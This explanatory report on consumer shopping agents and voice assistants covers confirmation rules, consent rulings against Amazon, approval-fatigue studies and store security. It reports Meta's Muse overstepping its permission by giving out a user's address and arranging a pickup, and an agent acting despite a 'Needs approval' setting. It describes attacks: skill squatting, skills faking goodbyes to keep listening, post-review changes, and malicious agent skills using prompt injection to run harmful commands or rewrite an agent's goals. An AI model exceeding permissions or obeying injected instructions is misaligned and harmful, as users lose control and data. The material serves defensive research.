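The rule also needs a reliable estimate of p. LookOut started with about 1,000 sample emails and kept learning from the user's behavior. Someone who sends flowers twice a year gives an agent far too little data to show whether it is right 99% of the time or 95%. LookOut's mistakes also did little harm, because a wrong guess usually just opened an unwanted calendar window. The designer of a shopping agent has more reason to set cautious thresholds by hand. Horvitz also let users set the thresholds themselves.

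Two smaller features of LookOut would suit a shopping agent. If a user didn't answer a question, LookOut withdrew it and took no action. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week instead of guessing. An agent unsure about a bouquet could similarly leave it in the basket without ordering it.

### What courts have counted as consent

Consumer law often requires the buyer's agreement even when an expected-utility calculation shows that skipping the question is efficient on average. Amazon faced this requirement in the United States and in Europe.

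The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sued Amazon in July 2014 over purchases that children made inside games and other apps. The charges ranged from 99 cents to $99.99, according to EdWeek Market Brief's *Amazon Faces Judgment in Case Over In-App Fees for Children*. In April 2016 a federal court in Washington State ruled against Amazon, holding that it was an unfair practice to bill account holders for these purchases without their "express informed consent", according to Proskauer's *FTC Prevails in Action Against Amazon for Unlawfully Billing Parents* (2016).

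Amazon had argued that customers preferred a "seamless, efficient mobile experience", in effect treating the absence of a password prompt as a benefit. According to the FTC, the court answered that a company could offer a smooth purchase and still obtain informed consent. The court also described the password prompts Amazon had introduced as "somewhat unpredictable". However, it refused the FTC's request for an order against future violations because it saw no real danger that they would recur. Davis+Gilbert reported that the case ended with refunds of up to $70 million.

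A child's tap in a game did not count as the parent's consent, and a child's spoken yes would probably be no better. The account holder has to agree, so a confirmation that anyone in the household can give is weak evidence of consent.

The German case concerned the Dash button, a small plastic device that ordered one chosen product, such as coffee capsules, each time the customer pressed it. In January 2019 the Munich Higher Regional Court upheld a ban on how Amazon sold through it. The published ruling, OLG München's *Unzulässigkeit des Angebots eines "Dash Buttons" für Bestellungen bei Amazon* (2019), identifies two breaches of the German Civil Code. The button had no label making clear that pressing it created a duty to pay, and Amazon did not give customers the product's main characteristics and total price immediately before they ordered.

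The missing price mattered because Amazon's terms allowed the price, the delivery cost and even the seller to change between one press and the next. The terms also allowed Amazon to send a similar product of the same brand if the one ordered was out of stock. The court struck out both terms as unclear.

Amazon gave customers information when they chose the product during set-up and in a notification after each order. According to Stadler and Königseder, in *Amazon Dash Button*, the lower court had already ruled that neither could replace the information the law requires before each order. Stadler Völkel's *Amazon Dash Button* notes that customers could also cancel for free within 15 minutes. Under Horvitz's rule, that would be a good reason not to ask for confirmation, but the button was still ruled unlawful.

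The Vienna Commercial Court found that ordering by voice through Alexa, like ordering with the Dash button, broke the law on distance selling, according to VKI's *Bestellmodus bei Amazons „Alexa“ und „Dash-Button“ nicht gesetzeskonform* (2021). VKI, the Austrian consumer association that brought the case, had complained that customers did not get enough information before ordering and never expressly confirmed that they were placing an order they had to pay for. Amazon withdrew its appeal on this point, which made the ruling final. It had already improved Alexa's ordering process during the case, and it stopped selling Dash buttons.

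None of these cases involved an agent built on a language model. An agent that shows the user the items and the total, then waits for approval, appears to meet the main objections in all three. A purchase made under limits set weeks earlier looks more like a press of the Dash button, since the customer agrees first and learns the price later. A company could reply that a spending limit caps the price, which the Dash button never did, or that the agent receives the information on the customer's behalf. A designer should get legal advice before relying on either argument in Europe.

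### How today's shopping agents ask

The best-known consumer agents still stop for approval before each purchase. Meta's Muse can keep comparing gifts after the shopper closes the app, but it needs the shopper's approval to buy one. According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says this applies to every purchase, even if the shopper has connected the store and saved a card. ChatGPT Wallet requires a face or fingerprint scan each time.

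Both scans are better than a spoken yes because they show that the phone's owner was there. Requiring a scan would have stopped the six-year-old, and a television can't provide one. Viv's 2016 demonstration also required a tap to make the purchase, but a tap doesn't identify the person tapping.

Amazon now lets American customers order by text message. Alexa finds the product, puts it in the basket and places the order (Loupia, 2026, *Après avoir bloqué l’IA de Meta, Amazon propose de faire ses achats*). Amazon also reports that Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). As in 2018, that figure counts people who used the service, many of whom may have bought nothing through it.

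Spending limits are less developed. OpenAI has described them as a future feature of its wallet. In the meantime, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* passes on a security executive's advice to give the agent a separate bank account with a small balance and to turn on alerts. This limit is crude but strong, because the bank enforces it whatever the agent does. With $60 in the account, payment for the $64 bouquet would fail, but the agent could still spend the $60 on the wrong flowers.

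An assistant can also commit a user without making a payment. In September 2026, Muse arranged the sale of a keyboard for Matt Robb in Toronto. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and set a pickup time without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Robb had a standing setting that allowed Muse to answer messages, but expected it to ask him again before a visit. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard.

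Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permission. Either way, a rule requiring confirmation before payments would not have covered this case, because Robb was receiving money. An assistant should also ask separately before disclosing a home address and before agreeing to a meeting.

Users can't always tell from the settings when an agent will ask for confirmation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. When the researchers set a permission in Anthropic's Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude still created an email draft without asking. A draft is harmless, but a user who had chosen that setting for purchases would expect Claude to ask before buying anything.

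### When people stop reading

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests carefully after approving many of them. Some of the best evidence comes from programmers, whose agents may ask permission dozens or hundreds of times a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that rate alone is little evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

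These testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing the requests with an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found similar behavior among 16 agent users. Only 3 reported reading requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them.

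Confirmation requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do to the files. A request to confirm a purchase is easier to judge because people understand prices.

Understanding the price doesn't guarantee a careful answer, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. The agent proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. A third group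 set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending and three other categories. The table shows how many approved two unrequested purchases when the agent asked.

| Unrequested purchase | Asked about every action | Model screened actions first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |

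People who faced all 18 requests approved the fewest unwanted extras, while those who set their own rules saw about 11 requests and approved the most, so fatigue doesn't explain this pattern. The people who set rules may have assumed that those rules had already filtered out anything doubtful. But 31 of the 35 had chosen "ask" for spending, so most had only postponed the decision. Setting rules didn't reliably save time either.

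The groups were small and nobody spent real money. Some participants may have wanted a lounge pass, in which case approving it wasn't a mistake. Yan's rules had no amounts, so the study didn't test how well a limit like $60 would work. Unlike an instruction to "ask", such a limit settles many cases in advance.

Careless approval changes the calculation in Horvitz's rule, because asking a question that the user answers wrongly is almost as bad as not asking. The next table uses the same invented values as before, where a mistake counts as a loss of 10. The table's 40% is roughly the share of all unrequested actions that Yan's first group approved, and its 86% is the share of Anthropic's testers who missed the dangerous command.

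| How often the user approves an action they don't want | Asking is the best option when the software is |
|---|---|
| Never | 10% to 99% sure |
| 40% of the time | 82% to 98% sure |
| 86% of the time | 91% to 93% sure |

The software should do nothing when its confidence is below the range for that user. An agent that is 50% sure about a purchase should ask an attentive user, but if the user approves almost everything, it should drop the idea or find out more first. Adding a confirmation step and then letting the agent propose doubtful purchases probably makes the user less safe.

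### Fewer interruptions or more control

There is a strong case for asking fewer questions when actions are frequent and a program can recognize the dangerous ones. Even a good question wastes time if the answer is nearly always yes, and people who tire of questions may switch them all off. Fatigue didn't affect Anthropic's automatic check in long sessions, and in October 2026 the company announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps.

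People who want more control can reply that an automatic check is less reliable for purchases than for dangerous commands. It can flag the deletion of a company's database as a mistake, but it can't determine whether the user's mother would prefer tulips. The AuthorizationBench results also suggest, but don't prove, that consulting the user helps the agent keep to its task. Few households buy so much that one question per purchase would tire them.

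For shopping, the second argument is better, provided the agent asks only about decisions that matter. It can search, compare products and fill the basket without asking, then ask once for approval of the whole order. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They were evidently reading the plans, though they may often have rejected one to improve it rather than to prevent harm.

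Repeat purchases, such as the same $6 bag of cat litter every week, don't need approval each time, at least where the law allows an order without a fresh confirmation. A spending limit works better for these, and it should cover the monthly total as well as each order. With only a $60 limit per purchase, an agent could still buy ten $59 bouquets.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, suggests showing whether the user can undo an action and asking more firmly when they can't. The request for the flowers might read, "Tulips to your mother at 14 Elm Street, arriving Tuesday. $58 including delivery and tax. You can cancel free until noon on Monday." If the only decent bouquet costs $64, the agent should begin its request by saying that the price is $4 over the user's limit, and buy nothing until the user answers.

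## Admitting third-party services and sending requests to them

A user who approves a $58 order of tulips is also trusting the florist who takes the money. On the older assistants, the user often hadn't chosen that business. The platform decided which outside services to admit, and its software then picked one for each request. A mistake in either step could send the request to a stranger.

### How Alexa chose a skill

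Amazon let any number of Alexa skills share an invocation name, whereas Google rejected duplicate names. Zhang and colleagues found 66 Alexa skills named "cat facts". Lentzsch and colleagues found that by January 2020 there were 81 named "space facts", and that 9,948 skills in the American store shared a name with at least one other. When a customer said a shared name, Alexa picked one of the skills by rules that Amazon did not publish.

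When skill names partly overlapped, Alexa chose the longest one that matched the customer's words, so a request for "funny cat facts" opened the skill of that name rather than "cat facts". That is usually what the customer wants, but people also add words out of politeness or habit. More than 85% of the 156 speaker owners surveyed by Zhang and colleagues preferred a natural phrase such as "open Sleep Sounds please" to the exact command. Anyone who published a skill called "sleep sounds please" could therefore expect to receive some requests meant for "sleep sounds". In a test with ten target skills on Alexa, adding "please" opened the skill with the longer name every time. On Google's assistant, most added words did not redirect the request, although misspelled versions of them got past its filter.

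Two teams tried to work out how Alexa chose between skills with the same name. One of them, Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, took ten groups of such skills and asked Alexa for each name (*Dangerous Skills Got Certified*, 2020). If the customer had already enabled one of the skills, Alexa opened it. Otherwise it opened the skill with the most ratings, and when the researchers disabled that one, it opened the skill with the next most. The researchers warned that a dishonest developer could move a skill up the order by posting fake reviews, and might not need many, since few skills had a large number.

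Lentzsch and colleagues found the same pattern in 50 pairs of skills, where Alexa chose the one with more ratings about four times in five. They then tried to change Alexa's choice by publishing two skills with the same name and having 12 volunteers rate the one it wasn't choosing. Two weeks after the ratings appeared, Alexa still chose the other. Ratings may therefore be partly a result of Alexa's choice, because a skill Alexa opens appears in the customer's app, where it is easy to rate. The skill Alexa kept choosing was also newer, and it asked users which country they lived in, while the other asked for nothing.

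### Whose skill was speaking

A customer who reached the wrong skill was unlikely to notice, because Alexa used the same voice for Amazon's own functions and third-party skills. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 people, about half of whom owned an Alexa device. Asked whether Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says, 62.4% said yes.

The researchers then explained what third-party skills were and played clips of Alexa at work. One clip showed a skill they had written to look like a parental control setting, and only 3% of participants recognized it as third-party. In another, a fake system message told the user to reconnect to the Wi-Fi by holding down a button that would actually have reset the device, and 88.6% thought the message was real. Experience didn't help much, as a third of all participants correctly attributed a baseball scores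 skill to an outside developer but only 22% of frequent users did.

The participants were students and online workers with degrees, so the general public would probably have done no better. But they judged short clips, and a customer at home might pick up other clues, such as a company's name in the welcome message.

Google gave its assistant a distinct accent and played a sound whenever a skill started or stopped. That was a better design, but Zhang and colleagues imitated the signals with recordings, and the participants in their study couldn't tell the difference. Such a signal works only if skills can't produce it.

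### Which florist gets the order

An assistant that chooses among florists decides who gets the sale, whereas a poor choice among cat fact services only wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Viv's design took account of cost and quality, but its inventors didn't settle which florist would come first when several could fill the order equally well, who would judge quality, or whether a florist could pay for a better position.

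A smart speaker will usually offer only one florist, because listening to a list of ten is tedious, and that default then decides nearly every sale. On a screen, the user can scroll past the first result. But an agent that orders by itself has as much influence over the sale even on a phone, since the user may see only the finished order.

A designer should therefore write down the ranking rule before any business asks for better treatment. If the user names a florist, the agent should use that florist or say that it can't. Otherwise, the agent can compare florists on price, delivery and reviews, and it should tell the user when a business has paid for its ranking. The approval request should also name the seller, which the tulip example in the previous section left out.

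### Words that Alexa misheard

Unique names don't solve the problem if the software mistakes one name for another. Kumar and colleagues measured how often Alexa made this kind of mistake, using 11,460 recordings of single words from 60 Americans in six regions, who each read 188 words aloud. They played every recording to Alexa 50 times because it did not always transcribe the same recording the same way. Alexa transcribed 68.9% of these queries correctly.

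That rate is a poor guide to everyday use, since a single word gives the software no context. An attacker needs predictable errors more than frequent ones. For 24 of the 188 words, Alexa was wrong more than half the time and gave the same wrong word in more than half of its errors. It mistook "coal" for "call" and "sail" for "sale". Eight of the 24 errors involved words that sound identical, and ten involved words that differ by a single sound, such as "wet" and "what".

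Predictable errors make skill squatting possible, in which someone publishes a skill whose name Alexa will confuse with another skill's, to receive requests meant for that skill. To test this, the researchers used half of the speakers to find 27 words that Alexa consistently got wrong. For each word, they built two skills, one with the right name and one with the name Alexa tended to mistake it for. They then played requests in the voices of the other 30 speakers.

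At least one request went to the wrong skill for 25 of the 27 words, or 92.6% (the paper's introduction says 91.7%). That count includes "Main", for which only 3.1% of requests went to the wrong skill, but the figure was 68% for the median word and 100% for "coal", "lung" and "sell". The researchers ran these tests in Amazon's developer environment without publishing any skills, so the results apply to the public store only if it works the same way.

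Some errors affected one group of speakers much more than others. Requests for "fade" went to a skill called "Feed" 59% of the time for speakers from the Mid-Atlantic states, compared with 15% overall. A developer who tests a skill's name only with colleagues from the same town could miss this error.

Kumar and colleagues also searched the store for real skills that Alexa might confuse, and found 381 pairs. One customer of Phish Geek, a skill about the rock band Phish, complained of getting facts like "Some fish have fangs!", presumably from a skill called Fish Geek. The researchers found no clear evidence that anyone had chosen a confusing name on purpose.

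### Test skills that reached real customers

Customers opened one popular skill by saying "sleep sounds". Zhang and colleagues published four skills with similar names. These also played sleep sounds, but they greeted users differently from the original and collected no private information.

According to the paper's introduction, more than 2,699 users opened the four copies in a month, but a more detailed table covering three weeks lists only 872. Neither total shows how many people reached the wrong skill, because some may have wanted the new ones. Users' behavior is better evidence of mistakes. People who opened "sleep sounds please" quit at once about ten times as often per user as people who opened a fifth skill whose name resembled nothing else. More than 20% of the requests that the copies couldn't handle were for sounds that only the popular skill offered.

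The same team built a scanner that compares how names sound and ran it on 19,670 third-party Alexa skills. It found 4,718 with a name that matched or closely resembled another skill's, or 2,630 if identical names, such as the 66 for "cat facts", are excluded. Most of those developers probably just chose an obvious name, but a few names are harder to explain innocently. One skill answered to "me a dog fact", which makes no sense as a name unless the developer hoped to catch people saying "tell me a dog fact".

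Three years later, Lentzsch and colleagues looked for organized abuse and found none. Several developers had registered variants of their own skills' names, apparently to catch customers whom Alexa would otherwise have failed to send to them. The researchers noted that Amazon may have removed worse cases before the study.

### Skills that only seemed to close

A customer could also reach the right skill and then fail to leave it. When someone said "stop", Alexa passed the word to the running skill, which had to close itself. Only "exit" made Amazon's own software end the session. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 91% of Alexa users had used "stop" and 14% had used "exit".

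A dishonest skill could therefore say "Goodbye" and stay open, sometimes for minutes, while its developer received the text of what people in the room were saying. Most users wouldn't have known, because about 78% judged whether a skill had finished by its last words or by silence rather than by the light on the device. Of the 9,582 requests that the team's published skills received in three weeks, 485 tried to stop the skill and 52 tried to open a different one. The team didn't exploit any of them.

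The platform itself should handle the command to stop and never let a third party decide whether to obey it. Likewise, an agent's stop button should cut off the agent's tools as well as the conversation.

### What certification caught

Careful certification by Amazon and Google might have kept out malicious or misleadingly named skills. Cheng and colleagues tested the reviewers between April 2019 and July 2020 by submitting simple skills designed to break the platforms' rules. The 55 rules they tested ranged from bans on hate speech and collecting children's data to a ban on using other companies' logos.

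| Skills submitted | Number | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon approved 193 of the skills on the first submission and rejected 41. The researchers changed the rejected skills so that the forbidden content appeared only after several sessions, and Amazon approved 38 on the second submission and the other three later. The researchers once submitted 20 skills in ten minutes from a single account, each breaking a different rule, and Amazon approved all 20 that day.

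Amazon's reviewers don't seem to have tested skills very thoroughly, usually trying fewer than three spoken exchanges with each. A reviewer who tries three sessions has only a 27% chance of catching a skill that misbehaves at random in one session out of ten, and will never catch one that waits until the fifth session. Some failures were more basic. One skill for children asked for the child's full name, which the rules forbade. The researchers' database showed that somebody at Amazon had entered full names while testing the skill, but it passed anyway.

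Google did clearly better than Amazon, especially with skills for children, though the comparison isn't quite fair to Amazon. For the riskiest content, the researchers added a spoken warning that the skill broke the rules for testing purposes. Google rejected some submissions because they looked like tests, and a real attacker wouldn't have included the warning. However, Amazon approved skills that announced they were breaking its rules.

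The researchers removed the forbidden content after each approval, and the platforms' usage data showed that it had reached no customers. To see what other developers had published, they tried 755 Alexa skills for children that had either a privacy policy or low ratings. They found 31 that broke the rules: 18 may have collected children's personal data, 9 carried advertising or sent children elsewhere, and 4 asked for good ratings. Among all 114 of Google's applications for children, they found one that broke the rules.

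In *SkillDetective*, Young, Liao and colleagues (2022) automated this kind of test and ran it on most of both stores. They found that 6,079 of 54,055 Alexa skills (11.2%) and 175 of 5,583 Google applications (3.1%) broke at least one rule. Both differences between the companies support the view that Google's review was stricter. But asking users for a five-star rating also breaks a rule, so these rates greatly overstate how many skills were dangerous.

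Reviewers were also poor at checking developers' identities. Lentzsch and colleagues opened developer accounts under the names Microsoft, Samsung, Ring and Withings. Amazon published skills from all four accounts, but objected when they tried the name Philips.

Hooda, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *SkillFence*, submitted an Alexa skill called PhitBit to Amazon for review. Its name sounds exactly like that of the fitness company Fitbit, and it linked to Fitbit's own sign-in page and privacy policy. Amazon's reviewers reported that PhitBit wasn't working, because Alexa kept sending their test commands to the real Fitbit skill. Review is supposed to prevent this kind of confusion, but Amazon later approved PhitBit. The researchers never published it.

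### Why one review was not enough

Even a perfect review could not have ensured that a skill would keep behaving as it did when Amazon approved it. Amazon's reviewers could read the skill's front end, which contained the invocation name, the intents and the sample phrases, but not the code on the developer's server. Developers had to go through certification again if they changed the front end, but they could change the server code without another review.

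Su and colleagues submitted a skill that asked, "Do you want to hear a joke?" After Amazon approved it, they changed the question on their server to "Are you home alone?" Both questions needed only phrases for yes and no, which the front end already contained, so it stayed the same and Amazon had nothing to review. An Android app's code, by contrast, is in the package that the developer uploads, so updating the app means uploading a new package for testing.

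The front end did limit what a skill could collect. As Cheng and colleagues pointed out, Alexa sent a developer only words that fitted the phrases and data types in the approved front end, so a skill built for yes-or-no questions couldn't later start collecting street addresses. But a developer could get around this limit by including data types that the skill didn't yet use. Lentzsch and colleagues did so with a trip planner, which started asking for phone numbers after approval. Amazon's reviewers could have asked why the skill included a data type it never requested, but they didn't.

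In 2019 the German security firm Security Research Labs (SRLabs) tested both platforms with applications that it altered after they had passed review. There were eight, four for each company, according to Wccftech's *Stories of Smart Spies*. SRLabs' *Smart Spies* (2019) describes two kinds of abuse. Some of the altered applications pretended to be unavailable and later asked for the user's password, supposedly for a security update. Others said goodbye but kept listening. The firm reported the flaws to both companies, but the attacks were still possible when it repeated some of the tests six weeks after going public.

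Reviewing every change to the code would not have been enough either, because many skills read out material from a website. Su and colleagues noted that a developer could get a news skill approved and then put something else on the site, without changing the skill's front end or code.

### How the companies replied

Amazon and Google acknowledged the naming problems that Zhang and colleagues reported. After the certification study, Amazon told Cheng and colleagues it had added more checks. Google said it would keep improving its process, took down the children's application that had broken the rules, and paid the team a reward. It also removed a catch-all data type that had let developers collect almost anything a user said. In the researchers' account, neither company's response included a new review when a developer changed the code.

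Amazon could have done more without seeing that code. It handled every reply, so it could at any time have stopped a skill from asking for a password. Zhang and colleagues built a checker that watched conversations for signs of a skill posing as Alexa or another skill. It caught all 25 attacks they had constructed. In real conversations, it flagged 341 moments when users seemed to be addressing Alexa and not the skill, and 326 were correct. Amazon apparently screened replies for offensive words, but Su and colleagues heard Alexa beep over a word at one time and say it normally at another.

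Despite these weaknesses, the studies of the older assistants found no criminal using a published skill to steal from customers. The researchers used their own skills to demonstrate diverted requests, false goodbyes and changes after approval. In other people's skills, they found mostly carelessness and advertising. Perhaps there was little to steal. A voice skill received only the words that Alexa passed to it and whatever the customer had agreed to share, and it never ran on the customer's computer.

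### The stores for agents

Agents now have their own stores, and criminals began using them within weeks. Many of these stores offer agent skills. Unlike the voice skills described so far, an agent skill is a folder of plain-language instructions that the model reads, often with some program code. The best-documented store is ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers.

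The security firm Koi Security began auditing ClawHub in late January 2026 and disclosed an organized campaign, called ClawHavoc, on February 1. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how the attackers published skills under names resembling popular ones and inflated the copies' download counts and ratings so that they ranked above the originals. Researchers had warned about both tactics in Alexa's store. This time, the skills also stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers, and the keys that programmers use to access other systems.

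The attackers needed one file of instructions and a week-old account to publish on ClawHub. By February 5, investigators had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

Estimates of how common such skills are differ greatly. The first two counts below come from *ASTELD* (2026), a proposed system for classifying agents, and the last comes from *SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills.

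| Count | Malicious | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first audit of ClawHub | 341 | 2,857 | 12% |
| Bitdefender, larger scan of ClawHub | 824 or more | 10,700 or more | about 8% |
| Academic study of several public stores | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |

The academic study counted only skills whose malicious behavior it had confirmed, and it covered far more than ClawHub, where the campaign was concentrated. The malicious share also depends on how fast a store is growing. *SKILLLITE* cites a March report by Cisco that more than 800 malicious skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub, which implies a total of about 4,000. Bitdefender found a similar number of malicious skills among more than twice as many skills.

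Counting entries can also exaggerate the number of attackers. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but it counted copies separately and found the same skill returning under new names and authors. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came mostly from a few large campaigns. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill, and ClawHub's download counts are unreliable because the attackers had inflated them.

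A user who picks an agent skill at random from all the public stores is therefore unlikely to get a malicious one. But someone browsing ClawHub in early 2026 faced a real risk, and the false rankings increased it by pushing malicious skills to the top.

### A clean package with a dirty errand

An installed agent skill should be easier to review than a voice skill, because the store holds the whole package and can read every line. Attackers got around this by keeping the harmful part outside the package. Of the 703 skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 (86.3%) offered an ordinary service but required the user or the agent to first install another program, which was the malware. A reviewer who read the package would find only an instruction to install something, which many honest packages also contain.

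Stores for agent skills have a weakness similar to that of Alexa's certification. A store can review a skill's folder, but the skill's behavior may depend on a download from elsewhere, which the developer can replace after the review. The counts above cover what was in the stores when they were checked, so they don't measure how many entries started out harmless and changed later.

After the reports of malicious skills, the stores began scanning their entries automatically. *Context Matters* (2026) found that ClawHub uses VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, along with a detector based on a language model. Skills.sh uses several outside scanners, and SkillsDirectory applies more than 50 fixed rules.

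The scan results are hard to use. ClawHub's scanners marked 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, compared with 23% at Skills.sh and 6% at SkillsDirectory. If 12% of ClawHub's skills had still been malicious, and the scanners had caught every one, about three-quarters of the warnings would have been false alarms. Some of those may have concerned careless code, which is worth fixing but isn't an attack. Users who see warnings on nearly half of the skills will soon ignore the warnings.

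Checking publishers might work better than checking entries. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no store tied a publisher's account to a verified identity, so nobody could tell the twelve accounts from honest newcomers. There are also fewer publishers to check. The 6,309 entries that *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) collected from ClawHub and another store, skillsmp, in summer 2026 came from only 2,392 publishers. Verification would put off some hobbyists, and a determined criminal can use someone else's identity, but it would make it much harder for a banned publisher to return under a new name the next day.

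### Descriptions that steer the model

Alexa matched requests to skills mainly by name, and a skill's description was written for customers. An agent's model chooses among its available tools and skills based on their descriptions, so developers write the text that determines how often the agent picks their product.

A florist might accurately describe a skill as "Orders bouquets for delivery in Ohio", or try to get more requests with "Use this for any gift, birthday or delivery." *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports that the ClawHavoc attackers used similarly broad descriptions so that their skills would start during many different tasks. Like "sleep sounds please", a broad description can divert requests to an attacker's skill, but it doesn't depend on mishearing and can work for thousands of unrelated requests.

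The text can give the agent instructions as well as get the skill selected. According to *SoK*, 91% of the malicious skills contained prompt injection, which led agents to carry out harmful commands with tools they were allowed to use. An Alexa skill could deceive the customer, but its description couldn't give Alexa instructions. Because the injected instructions are ordinary sentences, a scanner that looks for malicious code may miss them.

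A few of the skills were meant to change the agent permanently. *MalSkillBench* describes two that rewrote the agent's instructions to give it a new identity and new goals. Deleting a skill like that might not undo these changes.

The table compares what a reviewer can see with what the service can reach. An agent can also use tools that run on a developer's server, for example through the Model Context Protocol. These tools resemble voice skills more closely.

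| | Voice skill | Agent tool on a developer's server | Installed agent skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a store can read | Name, intents, sample phrases | Name, description, inputs | The whole package, but not what it downloads later |
| Can it change without a new package? | Yes | Yes | Yes, through downloads |
| Does its text guide the model? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What it can reach | What the assistant passes on | What the agent passes on | Whatever the agent can open on the computer |

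For the flower order, a tool on the florist's server is the safer choice. A dishonest florist could misuse the address, date and payment the tool receives, but the tool can't search the user's computer. An installed skill that does the same job might be able to open every file the agent can.

### Tying a service to a business

Stores could prevent some of the imitation by banning duplicate and similar names, but Google's ban led to name-grabbing, according to Hooda and colleagues. Outsiders registered names that overlapped with those of well-known companies such as Lyft and Papa John's, and the companies then couldn't use them. A ban would also have forced Amazon to decide which of the 66 developers should get the name "cat facts".

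Hooda and colleagues suggest a better test of identity. A company usually controls its own website, so if Fitbit's site links to a skill, that skill is very likely Fitbit's. Their browser extension, SkillFence, looked for such links. It then checked which websites and phone apps the person already used, enabled the matching skills and disabled others with similar names. In data from 116 users, it secured about 91% of the skills a user would need, with a false acceptance rate of about 20%. That error rate is too high for payments, and the extension must examine the user's browsing to work.

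The link from the company's website is worth keeping. An agent that wants to order from a florist could start at the florist's site and use only the tool linked there, regardless of what a search of a tool store returns. A stranger then can't receive the order just by publishing a tool with a similar name. The link doesn't show that the florist is honest, however, and a criminal can still link a fake website to a fake tool.

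The agent should also save a copy of each tool's description and inputs when the user approves it, and ask for approval again if they change. If a florist's tool that used to require an address and a date now requires the whole contact list, the agent should ask before the next order. This check would miss a change on the florist's server that doesn't alter the description, so the agent also has to limit what it sends. Installed skills need a sandbox for the same reason. A skill that compares bouquets should not be able to open the folder where the browser keeps its passwords.

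## Calling businesses on the user's behalf

A florist with no online shop or tool for agents can still take an order over the phone. Google built Duplex for businesses like this. Leviathan and Matias (2018) argued in *Google Duplex*, the company's first account of the system, that a restaurant or salon could take bookings from Google Assistant without changing its routine or training its staff.

But a phone call also involves the employee who answers, who hasn't authorized anything. A person sometimes made Duplex calls instead of the software, and Google did little to make this clear.

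### A caller for a few narrow tasks

Duplex booked tables and hair appointments, and asked businesses about their holiday opening hours. Leviathan and Matias called these subjects closed domains, meaning they were narrow enough for engineers to explore thoroughly. Duplex could not hold a conversation outside them. According to KQED, Scott Huffman, who ran engineering for Google Assistant, told reporters that the system worked only because its tasks were so narrow.

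During a call, speech recognition turned the employee's words into text. A neural network combined the text with features of the sound, the conversation so far and the details of the request, such as the service and the preferred time. It produced a written reply, which a speech program read aloud. Google trained the network on anonymized phone conversations, with a separate model for understanding each task.

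Even a simple booking can go wrong. "OK for 4" might mean four people or four o'clock, and the words that make the meaning clear may have come several sentences earlier, over the noise of a busy kitchen.

Duplex monitored itself for tasks it could not complete, such as an unusually complex appointment, and passed them to a human operator. Reporters saw this in June 2018, when Google let them play restaurant staff. An operator took over the call after Lauren Goode of Wired asked about allergies and a high chair, according to *Data Sheet—Google’s Duplex AI Proves Its Powers and Limitations* (Pressman and Lashinsky, 2018).

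Handing the call to a person is much better than guessing, but the software can only do this if it detects a problem. If it misunderstood "OK for 4" and the conversation continued smoothly, nothing would prompt it to hand over the call.

Operators also taught Duplex each new task. They listened as it phoned businesses and could change what it did during the call. Once it performed well enough, they let it call unsupervised. So some of the businesses' employees who thought they were talking to software also had a person listening.

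### How often people made the calls

In May 2019, *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* in The New York Times described a call to Lao Thai Kitchen in Albany, California. The caller ID read "Google Assistant", but the caller was a person working in a call center. He had an Irish accent, and he laughed and said no when asked whether he was a robot.

Google told the newspaper that about 25% of Duplex calls started with a human, and that a human stepped in during about 15% of the calls that started with software. De Looper's *Google Duplex sounds a lot like a human* interpreted the 15% as a share of all calls, while Voicebot's *Google Duplex is Using Humans to Make Restaurant Reservations* interpreted it as a share of only those that started with software.

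| What the 15% covers | Calls a human joined later | Calls the software handled alone |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 15% | 100% − 25% − 15% = 60% |
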